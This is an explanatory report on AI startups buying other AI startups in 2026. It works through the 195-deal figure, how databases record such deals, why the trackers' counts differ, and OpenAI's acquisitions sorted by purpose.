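# AI startups buying other AI startups: the 195 acquisitions of January to September 2026

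## What was counted, and the terms needed to follow it

AI startups bought 195 other AI startups between January 1 and September 29, 2026, according to Crunchbase News, the news service of the business-data company Crunchbase. That was 14% more than in all of 2025, while the number of buyers grew by only 2%. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, bought the most. The news aggregator Techmeme listed the Crunchbase News article, with these figures, on October 7, 2026.

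Here, an AI startup is a young, privately held company, usually funded by venture capital, whose main product is AI or depends on it. "Privately held" means that the company's shares do not trade on a stock exchange. A startup can be any size, so the term covers both OpenAI and a team of four with a prototype. An acquisition is a deal in which one company takes ownership or control of another.

### How a venture-funded startup lives

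Very few companies take venture capital. In the United States, fewer than 0.1% do, according to IO+'s *OECD launches startup database tracking 4.5 million companies* (2026). Companies that take it often spend more than they earn for years and cover the difference by selling new shares to investors. Each sale is called a funding round. The first rounds are usually called pre-seed and seed, followed by Series A, Series B and so on.

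In a round, the founders and investors agree on a price per share. The valuation is that price multiplied by the total number of shares in the company, including the new ones. Nobody has paid or promised to pay that sum. Promptfoo, whose software tests AI systems for security flaws, raised $18.4 million in a Series A round in July 2025 at a reported valuation of $86 million, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*. If the $86 million includes the new money, as such figures normally do, the investors in that round received about 21% of the company. Eight months later, OpenAI announced that it was buying the whole company.

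Carta, which makes software that startups use to record who owns their shares, has data on typical round sizes. Walker (2026), in *Carta Data LinkedIn*, published medians in July 2026 from more than 1,000 rounds that software companies had raised in the preceding six months. Walker guessed that at least half of those companies would count as AI companies.

| Round | Median amount raised | Median valuation | Median share of the company sold |
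|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | $4.1 million | $24.3 million | 18% |
| Series A | $14.4 million | $80 million | 18% |
| Series B | $25 million | $191 million | 12% |
| Series C | nearly $40 million | $391 million | under 10% |
| Series D | $63 million | $789 million | 8% |

A startup can never be certain of raising its next round. Carta's *State of Private Markets* reports 4,859 new rounds among Carta's customers in 2025, the fewest in at least six years and 41% below the 2021 peak. Walker found the same pattern in 2026, with early-stage valuations at record highs and fewer companies raising a round at all. A startup that cannot raise more money has to live on its revenue, find a buyer or close.

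Founders and employees usually hold common shares. Investors buy preferred shares, which carry extra rights. One of these is a liquidation preference, the right to receive a set amount from any sale before common shareholders receive anything. A sale can therefore repay the investors and leave an engineer's shares worthless. So an acquisition does not mean every shareholder made money, as Walker (2025) warns in *200 Startups on Carta Were Acquired in Q3 2025*.

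A startup usually ends up selling to another company, listing its shares on a stock exchange, or closing. An exit is the event that turns founders' and investors' shares into money or tradable stock, so the word normally means a sale or a listing. ICSB's *Summary Report Workshop on Start up Exits 24 May* (2024) also counts voluntary liquidation and bankruptcy as exits, and by that definition more than half of new businesses in OECD countries exit within five years. That statistic covers new businesses of every sort, most of which never had a venture investor.

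Exits in the narrower sense are usually sales. OECD's *Start-up driven innovation and growth* calls acquisition the dominant exit path for startups and their investors. The data company PitchBook has suggested the same for AI companies, and in October 2026 its *Reflection, Decart keep AI M&A train rolling; new era for new energy* pointed to two startups, Reflection and Decart, that were in talks to sell themselves to Nvidia and Amazon. Both buyers are listed companies, so neither deal would belong in a count of startups buying startups. Few startups are sold in any one period, though. Walker's *1.2 Percent of Carta Startups Were Acquired in H1 2025* reports that about 1.2% of the startups on Carta were acquired in the first half of 2025.

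### Ordinary acquisitions, acqui-hires and license-and-hire deals

In an ordinary acquisition, the buyer wants the business or the technology and plans to keep using it. For example, when OpenAI announced its purchase of Promptfoo on March 9, 2026, it planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that build and run AI agents (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI also promised to keep improving Promptfoo's free open-source testing tool, SecurityWeek reported.

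An acqui-hire is an acquisition made mainly to hire the team. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *What is an acquihire?*, the buyer takes the company, or a large part of its assets, to get a group of people who already work well together, then usually shuts the business down because it places little value on it. Cooley GO's *Acquihire*, from another law firm, adds that early investors tend to earn little from these deals or lose money. Calling a deal an acqui-hire means judging the buyer's motive, which buyers seldom state plainly. For example, OpenAI bought Roi, a personal finance app, in October 2025, and Roi shut down that month and deleted all its customers' data, according to TechRound's *Which Startups Have OpenAI Acquired So Far* (2025). But it is not an entirely clear example, because TechRound thought OpenAI wanted Roi's technology for personalization as well as its people.

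In a license-and-hire deal, the buyer pays to license a startup's technology and hires its key staff but does not buy the company, which continues, at least on paper, under its old owners. In March 2024, Microsoft made such a deal with Inflection, the developer of the chatbot Pi, licensing its models and hiring two of its founders and most of its employees. The investor Tomasz Tunguz writes in *The AI Acqui-Hire Wave* (2026) that Inflection "sold" for $650 million, and uses the same word for Google's $2.5 billion license-and-hire deal with the chatbot company Character.AI, although neither startup changed owners. Such loose usage is common, so two lists of "AI acquisitions" for the same year can differ even if neither contains a mistake.

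### When the buyer is itself a startup

*Early Stage Startup Acquisitions Jumped 30 Percent in H1 2025* (Walker, 2025) says that startups typically rank third among the large groups of startup buyers, after the biggest technology companies and private equity firms (investment funds that buy whole companies). The Crunchbase News figure covers only some of the purchases made by startups. These purchases differ from one by Microsoft or Google in ways that matter to the sellers.

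A private buyer's shares have no ready market. A seller paid in Microsoft stock can look up its price and, once any agreed waiting period is over, sell it the same day, but a seller paid in a private company's stock generally has to wait until the company lists, arranges a sale for its shareholders or consents to a private one. Until then, the stock's value depends on the price investors agreed to most recently or will agree to next, and estimates can differ widely. In October 2026, OpenAI was trying to persuade investors that it was worth $1.43 trillion, while PitchBook calculated a value closer to $1 trillion. If PitchBook is right, a seller who accepted OpenAI shares at the company's own price would have received about 30% less than the value stated in the contract.

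The buyer's accounts are mostly unpublished too. PitchBook's *Due Diligence Guide* notes that private companies don't have to disclose their earnings or have their financial statements audited. A seller can ask to see the buyer's accounts before signing, but outsiders trying to judge whether the buyer can afford its purchases have to rely on leaks, occasional statements and estimates.

The buyer may also depend on its next funding round. Venture investors put a record $285.5 billion into startups in the first quarter of 2026, and 43% of it went to OpenAI in a single $122 billion round, according to CB Insights' *Venture Report Q1 2026* (2026). A company that raises that much at once presumably expects to rely on outside money for some time. If that money stopped, the sellers' new shares would lose value at the same time as the product they had sold lost its funding. A large listed company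 can also run into trouble, but it usually has profits from other businesses to draw on.

### How a deal gets into a database

No public register lists startup acquisitions, and two private companies can often complete a small one without announcing it. The firms that sell data on startups therefore have to piece the record together.

Crunchbase relies heavily on contributors. According to *Understanding Trends, Patterns, and Dynamics in Global Company Acquisitions* (Kalhor and Bahrak, 2024), large investment firms send it monthly updates about the companies they own, and executives, founders and investors edit their own profiles. Software and human analysts then check these updates and edits. Contributors attach a source, such as a news article or a regulatory filing. Venture firms that keep their entries current get benefits such as cheaper access to the database, as *Are Investors Biased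 Against Women?* (2021) explains. Crunchbase also uses software to scan newswires and takes in data from outside suppliers, according to *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024).

The result is a table in which each row gives a buyer, the company it bought, the type of deal, the date and sometimes the price. Many rows have gaps. Kalhor and Bahrak started with 152,923 acquisitions and kept 92,788 after removing duplicates, undated deals and companies whose profiles lacked details such as a city or a founding date. A real acquisition was dropped if the buyer's profile had no city, so the 39% they removed is not an error rate. But duplicates or missing dates would distort a simple yearly count unless someone cleaned the table first.

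PitchBook's software first collects public information from news articles, filings, websites and press releases. Its staff then confirm the details, and another team contacts companies every quarter to fill in what is missing. PitchBook offers nothing in return for updates, so it probably gets less help from investors than Crunchbase does and has less reason to worry about contributors' motives.

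Carta counts acquisitions among its own customers, so a sale should appear in its records even if the press never reports it. Walker counted a record 200 acquired startups in the third quarter of 2025, about half of them at the pre-seed or seed stage, and estimated that at least 30% of the companies acquired that year were AI companies. If that share held for the quarter, about 60 AI companies on Carta alone were sold in three months, to buyers of any kind. Carta publishes only aggregated, anonymized figures and leaves out customers whose contracts forbid the use of their data, so outsiders cannot match its deals with those in other counts. Walker also cautions that Carta cannot see whether founders and employees did well from a sale or the buyer paid roughly what the investors had put in.

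Every method that depends on publicity favors large deals. *Benchmarking Venture Capital Databases*, by Retterath and Braun, ranked Crunchbase and PitchBook among the most complete and accurate sources, but found that larger funding rounds were more likely to be recorded than smaller ones. Acquisitions probably follow the same pattern, in which case the missing ones are mostly acqui-hires of tiny teams. Tunguz says most AI acquisitions are talent deals at undisclosed prices, so many deals may be missing. *PHBench* (2026), which used Crunchbase records to predict funding, reports that they are more complete for American companies with institutional investors than for foreign or self-funded ones.

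Counts also depend on when a deal is recorded. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Acquire Startup Astral, Expanding Push Into Coding* (March 2026) reported that OpenAI's purchase of Astral, a maker of programming tools, had not yet closed when OpenAI announced it. A database that records deals when they are announced has to delete any that collapse. Candy and Harrison's *Innovation Economy Update H1 2026* (2026), a J.P. Morgan report, includes SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of the coding company Cursor in its first-half figures, although the deal was still pending. The report's dollar totals cover only deals with a published price. Such a total would leave out OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo, whose price was never announced (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents*, 2026), while a count of deals would give it the same weight as the Cursor purchase.

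It is also hard to decide whether Astral counts as an AI company. OpenAI (2026) describes Astral's products as open-source tools for Python, a programming language. They install software packages and check code for errors, and they do not depend on AI. By the definition given earlier, Astral is not an AI startup, even though its team was to join the group at OpenAI that builds Codex, an AI coding agent. Someone else might well classify it differently. Crunchbase attaches several categories to a company and lists them alphabetically, so Kalhor and Bahrak had to compare each company's description with its labels to guess which was its main business.

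## What the figure shows about pace and concentration

A 14% rise to 195 implies 171 deals in 2025, since a rise from 170 would round to 15% and a rise from 172 would round to 13%.

The 14% increase understates how much faster the buying has become, because it compares nine months of 2026 with all of 2025. AI startups made the 195 acquisitions in the 272 days from January 1 to September 29, or about five a week, compared with a little over three a week in 2025. At that pace, they would finish 2026 with about 262 deals, about 53% more than in 2025, though a bad autumn for AI funding could easily make that projection too high.

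Startup sales in general have grown much less. PitchBook-NVCA (2026), a quarterly report by PitchBook and the National Venture Capital Association, counted 874 exits by American venture-backed companies in the first half of 2026. Doubling that gives 1,748, about 11% above the report's figure for 2025. The comparison is rough because these exits include stock market listings and sales to every kind of buyer. Still, a market-wide upturn would explain only a small part of the 53% rise.

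### More purchases per buyer

Techmeme's listing gives the growth in the number of buyers, 2%, but not the number itself. There were at most 171 buyers in 2025, because each made at least one of that year's 171 purchases. Even allowing for rounding, 2% growth means 2026 had at most four more buyers. The number of deals rose by 24, so the number of repeat purchases, meaning a company's second or later purchase in the same period, must have risen by at least 20.

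In other words, the average number of acquisitions per buyer rose by about 12% (1.14 divided by 1.02).

Scaling the nine-month deal count up to a full year is reasonable because deals accumulate roughly in step with time. Doing the same with the number of buyers would overstate it, because each company is counted only once, however often it buys. As the year goes on, a growing share of deals comes from companies already counted, and new buyers appear more slowly.

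The number of deals per buyer can rise during the year even if every buyer keeps the same pace. Suppose that 12 startups each buy one company every six months, with two buying in January and July, another two in February and August, and so on. Together they will have made 12 purchases by the end of June, 18 by the end of September and 24 by the end of December. Because the number of buyers stays at 12, deals per buyer rises from 1 to 1.5 to 2. Scaling the September figures up to a full year would correctly give 24 deals, but it would give 16 buyers instead of 12.

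The number of deals per buyer therefore tends to rise with the length of the period. The 2026 ratio was already 12% higher than the 2025 ratio, despite having had less time to build up, which suggests that repeat buying has increased by more than 12%. However, a rush of first-time buyers late in the year would lower the ratio. One first-time buyer, Bolt.new, which makes an AI coding tool, completed its acquisition on September 29, the last day of the count, according to Privsource's *AI & Machine Learning Acquisitions in 2026*.

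The 2% increase in buyers needs the same correction, because it compares nine months of 2026 with all of 2025. The full-year increase will be larger. If new buyers kept appearing at the same rate through December, it would be about 37%. That rate will almost certainly fall, for the reason just given, so the increase should end up between 2% and 37%. The number of buyers therefore appears to have barely grown partly because the count stops in September. It is probably growing, but more slowly than the number of deals.

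### What the average leaves out

Deals per buyer is an average, so it can be the same in very different markets. Ten companies average two purchases each if every company makes two, or if one makes eleven and the others make one each. The 20 or more additional repeat purchases in 2026 could have come from OpenAI alone or from 20 different companies.

OpenAI made the most acquisitions, according to the published figures, but they don't include its total. Ten purchases would be 5% of the 195 and thirty would be 15%, and either might be enough for first place if most other buyers made only one or two. Measuring concentration properly would require every buyer's share.

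The figures also don't show how much money changed hands, since a $5 million acqui-hire counts the same as a $5 billion purchase. But a single large deal can distort a total based on price. *AI Quarterly Report Q1 2026* (2026), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, puts the value of AI acquisitions in the first quarter of 2026 at 2,486% above the year before, mainly because of SpaceX's $250 billion purchase of xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok. That deal made up 72% of the value of all American startup exits that quarter. Elon Musk controlled both companies, and PitchBook-NVCA treats the deal as closer to a reorganization of his holdings than an ordinary acquisition. A count, which would include it as one deal among hundreds, seems more accurate in this case.

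Most deals have no published price to add up. Tunguz counted about 5,700 acquisitions of AI and machine-learning companies between 2020 and 2025, and only 21% had a disclosed value. The number without one grew from 398 in 2020 to 1,271 in 2025. Tunguz is a venture investor with an interest in showing that startups find buyers, and published totals without the list of deals. But the data came from PitchBook, and PitchBook-NVCA similarly found that 86.8% of startup acquisitions across all industries in the first quarter of 2026 had no disclosed value.

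The missing prices are harder to interpret. Tunguz assumes that the undisclosed deals are mostly small teams joining larger companies. PitchBook-NVCA goes further and takes the missing prices as a sign of steep markdowns and poor returns for investors. Both explanations are plausible, since sellers who get a good price usually want others to know. But neither is a measurement, and a private buyer has little reason to publish even a good price.

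Tunguz found that among deals with published prices, the 75th percentile, the size that a quarter of deals exceed, rose from $82 million in 2020 to $248 million in 2025. These deals are clearly not typical, so multiplying 195 by a figure like that would give a misleading total.

### Deals that surface late

Databases keep adding old deals. PitchBook continuously adjusts its historical data as new information comes in, according to its *Q4 2025 Emerging Tech Indicator*, and the revisions continue for years. In the edition covering the end of 2025, PitchBook-NVCA counted 1,273 American exits in 2024. The figure rose to 1,287 three months later and to 1,296 three months after that. Even the total for 2022 grew by 16 over the same six months.

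PitchBook-NVCA also publishes estimates for recent periods, and these can be too high. Its first estimate for 2025 was 1,635 exits, which it cut to 1,578 in the next edition.

The delay is visible over weeks as well as years. Privsource, a website that helps companies find buyers, had a list of 362 AI deals for 2026, with deals dated up to October 14. A later list, with deals dated up to November 13, had 407. Not all the additions were new deals. The advisory firm Stout bought Flightline on October 13, but the earlier list had missed it. In *Data*, Hathaway avoids very recent figures because information about small startups arrives so slowly. Hathaway is writing about funding rounds, but an unannounced sale of a four-person company is presumably at least as easy to miss.

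The Crunchbase News figure probably understates the growth in deals, because the 2025 deals had at least nine more months to be reported. If one in ten of the 2026 deals were still missing in October (a hypothetical share), the true total would be about 217, up 27% on 2025 before any adjustment for the shorter period.

Deals per buyer, by contrast, may be overstated. Reporters notice when OpenAI buys a company, but a purchase by a startup with 30 employees can take months to reach a database, if it ever does. An early count would therefore miss more of the obscure one-time buyers than the famous, frequent ones. Some of the 12% rise could disappear as databases add the missing deals.

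### Where "AI startup" ends

The count includes only deals in which both companies are AI startups, so the classification of either company can decide whether a deal is included. PitchBook discusses Stripe's $8 billion purchase of OpenRouter as an AI exit, but Stripe is a payments company. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor belongs in the count only if SpaceX, a publicly listed rocket company that has absorbed xAI, still qualifies as an AI startup.

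Whether some smaller deals count as one AI startup buying another also depends on how someone described the companies in a profile. Clio sold management software to law firms for years before it had much AI to offer, but Privsource now describes it as a provider of legal AI technology. GRAI, an AI music company, bought Hangout FM, a social music service whose main attraction is listening with other people.

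A few doubtful cases probably matter, because the labels are unlikely to stay the same from year to year. Almost every software company now has reason to describe itself as an AI company. Walker reported that AI companies' share of the startups acquired on Carta rose in each of the first three quarters of 2025. Some of that increase must be real, since founders are starting more AI companies, but some may be relabeling.

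Any such shift has a magnified effect on the count because both companies must carry the AI label. Suppose startups buy 1,000 other startups every year and choose them without regard to whether they do AI. If 40% of the buyers and 40% of the companies they buy carry the label, 160 deals will have AI on both sides (40% of 40% of 1,000). If both shares rise to 50%, the count will be 250. That is a 56% increase, slightly more than the rise in pace worked out above, with no additional purchases. In practice, AI companies already prefer to buy AI companies, which weakens the effect, and a jump of ten percentage points in a year would be large. But relabeling could still account for a noticeable part of the growth in deals.

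Changes in how older software companies describe themselves are a less convincing explanation for the rise in deals per buyer. If many of these companies had entered the count that way, the number of buyers should have jumped too, but it rose by only 2% in the nine months.

### Why other trackers give other numbers

Other firms' counts of AI acquisitions range from fewer than 200 to several thousand, mostly because they differ in scope. CB Insights counted 172 AI startup acquisitions in the third quarter of 2025, according to Crowdfund Insider's *AI Funding on Track to Double 2024's Record Total of $108B* (2025). That is almost the same as the total implied by Crunchbase News for all of 2025, but CB Insights includes every kind of buyer. At that rate, there would be about 700 such deals a year, with AI startups as the buyers in about a quarter of them. This estimate is rough because it combines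 two databases.

PitchBook-NVCA has better data on startups as buyers, though the data aren't specific to AI. It counted 1,029 acquisitions of American venture-backed companies in 2025. Other startups made 38.4% of them, or about 395, but accounted for only 22.3% of the total deal value. Their acquisitions were therefore smaller on average than those of other buyers, at least among deals with a known price.

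Tunguz counted 1,271 AI acquisitions without a price in 2025, more than the 1,029 acquisitions PitchBook-NVCA counted in all industries that year, with or without a price, even though both used PitchBook's data. This is probably because PitchBook-NVCA includes only the first sale of an American company with venture funding, while Tunguz also counted companies that are foreign or never had a venture investor. With Intelligence, part of S&P Global, counted far fewer deals, with 1,634 AI-related deals in North America from 2021 to 2025, according to Wealth Professional's *AI M&A surges as software captures nearly three-quarters of North American deals* (2026).

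Privsource's *Top AI & Machine Learning Acquirers (2017-2026)* has the loosest rules. It covers buyers of any kind and includes some "deals" that are not acquisitions. It lists a $29 million funding round for the software company RapidCanvas twice, with the investors as buyers. Its separate list for 2026 also includes a bridge loan and a non-binding term sheet. But it records the legal AI company Lexroom's purchase of two companies as one deal.

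| Source | What it counts | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crunchbase News | AI startups bought by AI startups | January 1 to September 29, 2026 | 195 |
| Crowdfund Insider, citing CB Insights | AI startups bought by anyone | Third quarter of 2025 | 172 |
| Walker | Carta's customers in any industry, bought by anyone | Third quarter of 2025 | 200 |
| PitchBook-NVCA | American venture-backed companies in any industry, bought by anyone | 2025 | 1,029 |
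| Privsource | AI deals of any kind, including some funding rounds | 2026, to November | 407 |
| Wealth Professional, citing With Intelligence | AI-related deals in North America | 2021 to 2025 | 1,634 |
| Tunguz | AI and machine-learning companies, bought by anyone | 2020 to 2025 | about 5,700 |

The trackers with figures for both years agree that AI deals have increased. Privsource has 185 for 2025 and more than twice as many for 2026. CB Insights counted 181 AI acquisitions in the second quarter of 2025, and its July newsletter, *AIming high* (2026), gives 447 AI exits for the same quarter of 2026. The second figure appears to include stock market listings, but there are far too few of those to explain the difference. Either sales of AI companies more than doubled in a year, or CB Insights now calls more companies AI, or both. The trackers' agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems,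 because these firms read many of the same press releases and are all tempted to widen the label. They disagree about startup sales as a whole. CB Insights reported a 10% fall in acquisitions across all industries in the second quarter of 2026, while PitchBook-NVCA's count of American exits rose.

Rankings of buyers vary even more than totals do. Tunguz ranks the consulting firm Accenture first, with 21 AI acquisitions from 2020 to 2025, and Apple second, with 17. Privsource ranks Nvidia first over ten years, with 10 deals, but for 2026 it has OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tied at four each. Among the biggest technology companies, Google bought the most AI startups in the first quarter of 2026, according to the April issue of CB Insights' *AIming high*. One of Google's purchases was Wiz, a cloud security company that some trackers would not class as AI. Google had announced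 that deal a year earlier.

This is consistent with OpenAI's first place in the Crunchbase News count, which excludes listed companies such as Accenture, Apple, Nvidia and Google. Counts over long periods also put companies that started buying recently at a disadvantage.

Privsource's numbers for individual buyers are too low. It counts four Anthropic purchases for the whole decade, all in 2026, but Pipeline Road (2026) names two from 2025, Humanloop and Bun. Its figures allow for at most one OpenAI purchase before 2026, but PitchBook-NVCA names two from 2025 alone, the hardware company io ($6.5 billion) and the software company Statsig ($1.1 billion).

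Databricks is a harder case. The data and AI company leads PitchBook-NVCA's ranking of startup buyers since 2022, in which OpenAI is seventh. Databricks was still private when that ranking appeared, so it could in principle have come first in the Crunchbase News count. Either OpenAI bought more AI startups than Databricks did in 2026, or Crunchbase News did not class Databricks as an AI startup.

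## Who is buying, and what they buy

OpenAI made one acquisition in 2023, two in 2024 and eight in 2025, according to the Crunchbase data in Pipeline Road's *OpenAI Accelerates M&A in 2026* (2026). It made six between January 1 and March 19, 2026. At least six more became public before the count closed on September 29, bringing the total for the period to at least 12. OpenAI had also bought the personal finance app Hiro by August, so the total is at least 13 unless Hiro was one of the first six.

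OpenAI's twelve or thirteen purchases would be 6% or 7% of the 195 acquisitions Crunchbase News counted. The actual share may be a little lower, because at least two of the companies, the toolmaker Astral and the talk show TBPN, are not AI startups. It could also be higher, if OpenAI bought small teams without announcing it.

Across all buyers, repeat purchases (a company's second and later acquisitions) rose by at least 20 between 2025 and the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI's rose from 7 to 11 or 12, so it accounts for only four or five of the increase. Unless OpenAI made many unreported purchases, most of the increase came from companies that get much less attention.

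### OpenAI's purchases by purpose

OpenAI often gives more than one reason for a purchase, so sorting its purchases by reason takes some judgment. Crunchbase counted one purchase in 2025 and one or two in early 2026 that are not listed here.

| Purpose | Company | Announced or reported | What it made | Within the count's dates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tools | Astral | March 19, 2026 | Free tools for Python programmers | Yes, but not an AI company |
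| Coding tools | Ona | June 11, 2026 | Cloud workspaces for coding agents | Yes |
| Coding tools | Pierre | November 4, 2026 | Code storage and tools for displaying code | No |
| Testing | Context.ai | April 2025 | Analytics for AI products | No |
| Testing | Statsig | September 2025 | Software for testing changes to a product | No |
| Testing | Neptune.ai | December 3, 2025 | Software for monitoring the training of AI models | No |
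| Testing | Promptfoo | March 9, 2026 | Security tests for AI systems | Yes |
| Business deployment | Convogo | January 2026 | Software for leadership assessments | Yes |
| Business deployment | Tomoro | About May 2026 | AI systems built for individual companies | Yes |
| Business deployment | Northslope | July 8, 2026 | AI systems built for individual companies | Yes |
| Business deployment | Orchestra Bio | October 20, 2026 | Software for coordinating drug development | No |
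| Consumer apps | Global Illumination | August 2023 | Creative tools and an online game | No |
| Consumer apps | Multi | June 2024 | Screen sharing for remote teams | No |
| Consumer apps | Crossing Minds | July 2025 | Product recommendations for online shops | No |
| Consumer apps | Roi | October 2025 | Personal finance app | No |
| Consumer apps | Software Applications (Sky) | October 23, 2025 | AI assistant for Mac computers | No |
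| Consumer apps | Torch | January 2026 | Software that combines medical records | Yes |
| Consumer apps | Hiro | By August 2026 | Personal finance app | Yes |
| Consumer apps | NextSlide | August 2026 | AI tool for making presentations | Yes |
| Consumer apps | Odessia | November 2026 | Travel service | No |
| Hardware | io | May 2025 | AI devices, in development | No |
| Hardware | Glass Imaging | September 2026 | AI software for cameras | Yes |
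| Media | TBPN | April 2, 2026 | Live talk show about technology and business | Yes, but not an AI company |
| Data systems | Rockset | June 2024 | Database for searching fresh data quickly | No |

Some of these companies made products for businesses but appear under consumer apps because their teams went to work on ChatGPT or their technology suits it.

### Coding tools and Pierre

OpenAI's coding purchases fit together more closely than the rest because they all support Codex, its coding agent. Codex grew from just over 2 million weekly users in March 2026, when OpenAI announced the Astral deal, to more than 5 million by June, when it announced the Ona deal.

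OpenAI wants Codex to take part in planning changes, installing the software that code relies on, running tests, fixing what breaks and keeping programs working for years, as well as writing code. An agent needs much the same tools for this work as a person does, and Astral's Python tools already handle some of these steps.

Ona provides cloud workspaces where an agent can keep working for hours or days. An agent running on a programmer's laptop may have to stop when the laptop is closed. A company can keep these workspaces in its own cloud account, where it decides which systems and passwords the agent can use and logs what the agent does. Ona had already served 2 million developers, and some of its customers were also OpenAI's. Its team joined the Codex team after the deal closed on August 10, two months after the announcement, according to Landgraf's *Ona is joining OpenAI*.

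OpenAI announced its purchase of Pierre Computer Company on November 4, five weeks after the count closed. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI to acquire developer tooling startup Pierre Computer*, calls Pierre a "low-profile" startup, and neither company published a price. Pierre's paid service, Code Storage, lets apps and AI agents store code using Git, the program most software teams use to record changes to their code. Pierre reports that the service cut code retrieval time by about 70% for one customer, the AI startup Lovable.

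Pierre also makes open-source libraries, which anyone can build into their own products for free. One, Trees, displays the files in a project and flags recent changes. Another, Diffs, shows which lines of a file have changed, so that a person can check an agent's work without rereading everything. OpenAI pointed out in its announcement that anyone who had looked through files or reviewed a change in the Codex app had already used both.

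OpenAI presumably bought Pierre for its people and for Code Storage, since it could have kept using the free libraries without buying the company. OpenAI (2026) calls the group behind these products a small team and praises its attention to detail. It also gives a technical reason for the purchase, which is that the systems around Git have to change when many agents work on the same code at once, a problem OpenAI had run into itself. Two days earlier, OpenAI had described Pando, a system its engineers had built to run Git at a larger scale.

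OpenAI plans to add Code Storage's features to Codex, and the Pierre team will help develop new products. Deutscher reports that observers saw the deal as a challenge to GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service. The announcement gives this some support, because OpenAI writes about shaping the future of code management across the industry. But a small team and a storage service are far from a replacement for GitHub.

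### Teams for ChatGPT, including NextSlide and Odessia

OpenAI's first publicly announced acquisition, the New York design studio Global Illumination, set a pattern that many later ones followed. The studio's staff had worked with Instagram, YouTube and Pixar, and its projects included an open-source online game. Little of this related to chatbots, but the team went to work on ChatGPT and other core products, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT creator OpenAI acquires creative AI startup Global Illumination*.

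Later purchases were often closer to what ChatGPT does. OpenAI bought Software Applications, the maker of Sky, which could see what was on a Mac user's screen and help with writing, planning or coding (OpenAI, 2025). Former Apple employees had founded the company in 2023, and some of them had helped create the technology behind the iPhone's Shortcuts app. All of its roughly dozen staff were to join OpenAI, which planned to put their technology into ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Acquires AI Startup Founded by Former Apple Employees* (2025).

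Torch used AI to combine and analyze medical records. OpenAI reportedly paid $100 million for it in January 2026 and moved its technology and team into ChatGPT Health, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Torch Acquisition Adds to a Busy M&A Push* (2026).

NextSlide, whose software turned prompts, notes and research into editable presentations, was among the youngest companies that OpenAI bought. It started in mid-2025 and was about a year old when news of the sale came out in August 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI buys NextSlide as it builds an office suite inside ChatGPT*. Verdict reported that its founder, Ahmed Beshry, wrote on LinkedIn that the deal had happened "earlier this year", so the company was even younger when it was sold. Beshry had previously co-founded Caper AI, a maker of smart shopping carts that the grocery delivery company Instacart bought in 2021.

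Beshry wrote that the NextSlide team was now "helping build ChatGPT". Stan argues that OpenAI is assembling an office suite to compete with Microsoft, its largest investor and the owner of PowerPoint. ChatGPT can already handle documents and files, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Work agent can act across a user's apps and work on a project for hours. These products support Stan's argument better than the purchase does, because a team that made presentation software may be working on something else at OpenAI, as the makers of an online game did. Stan also regards most of OpenAI's smaller purchases as "recruitment exercises with a product attached". If that is true, a target's old product is a poor guide to the buyer's plans.

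Odessia, a travel startup that OpenAI acquired, is harder to classify. Francis Davidson, a co-founder of the short-stay rental company Sonder, said that AI agents worked throughout Odessia, including in customer support, legal affairs, design and partnerships (Kervin, 2026, *OpenAI acquires Odessia, a travel startup built with AI agents*). A company that hands so much work to agents can presumably stay small. OpenAI might have wanted a travel service for ChatGPT, people who had learned to run a company largely with agents, or both. The deal became public on November 11, too late for the count to include it. It would have been a doubtful case anyway, because a travel company that uses AI to run its own business does not necessarily sell an AI product.

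It is doubtful whether OpenAI's Convogo deal was an acquisition at all. Convogo made software that automated leadership assessments for executive coaches and human resources departments. OpenAI hired the team in January 2026 but did not buy the intellectual property, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Acqui-hires Convogo Team, Shuts Down Leadership Software Product*. PitchBook still counted the deal as OpenAI's ninth acquisition in a year, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI acquires Convogo team in latest acqui-hire move* (2026), and Crunchbase counted it too. If other small deals in the databases are similar, some of the 195 acquisitions may be team hires. The descriptions are also unreliable, since Pipeline Road calls Convogo a consulting firm.

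### Northslope and business deployment

In July 2026, the OpenAI Deployment Company agreed to buy Northslope, a firm that builds AI systems for individual companies. OpenAI had launched this arm in May to help businesses use AI in their main operations. OpenAI controls the arm, owns most of it and gave it $4 billion for acquisitions, according to *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models* (Dina, 2026). The arm had already bought Tomoro, which does similar work.

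Northslope, with hundreds of forward-deployed engineers, is far larger than Sky, which has about a dozen employees. A forward-deployed engineer works inside a customer's business, learns how its staff do their jobs and builds AI systems to suit them. This takes a lot of labor, even with a good model. For example, if a bank wants an AI agent to handle loan applications, someone still has to connect the agent to the bank's records and decide which applications a person should check.

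Northslope's engineers were to join OpenAI's deployment arm instead of the teams behind ChatGPT or Codex. OpenAI could expect to keep making money from its models and still want more engineers, because customers who cannot get a model to work will not pay for much use of it. Dina therefore goes too far in taking the purchase as a sign that selling models is no longer profitable and that this is why OpenAI wants to be present when customers put them to use.

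The deal is also hard to count. Northslope mainly sells its engineers' work, so it could be classed as either an AI startup or a consulting firm. The deployment arm is a separate company, so a database might list it as a buyer in its own right. That would leave OpenAI with two fewer purchases in the period, add one to the number of buyers, and slightly lower the average number of deals per buyer. Like the Astral deal, this one still needed regulatory approval when the companies announced it.

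OpenAI's acquisition of Orchestra Bio takes it into a specific industry, drug development. Developing a drug involves many teams inside and outside a company, often with separate computer systems. Orchestra Bio's agents track the studies and show how a change in one part of a program, such as a late result, could affect the others. Scientists and program leaders still make the decisions, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Acquires Orchestra Bio to Develop AI Tools for Drug Programs* (2026). Orchestra Bio's team and technology will become part of Rosalind, OpenAI's set of models and tools for life sciences research.

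### Testing, hardware and a talk show

OpenAI planned to add Promptfoo's technology to a product it sells, while Neptune.ai's software is useful to OpenAI's own researchers. The software tracks thousands of measurements from inside a model as it learns. Training a large model can take weeks, and researchers need to notice problems quickly. Mergr's *OpenAI Mergers & Acquisitions* dates the Neptune.ai deal to December 3, 2025, but lists only five acquisitions by OpenAI in total, another sign that trackers miss many deals.

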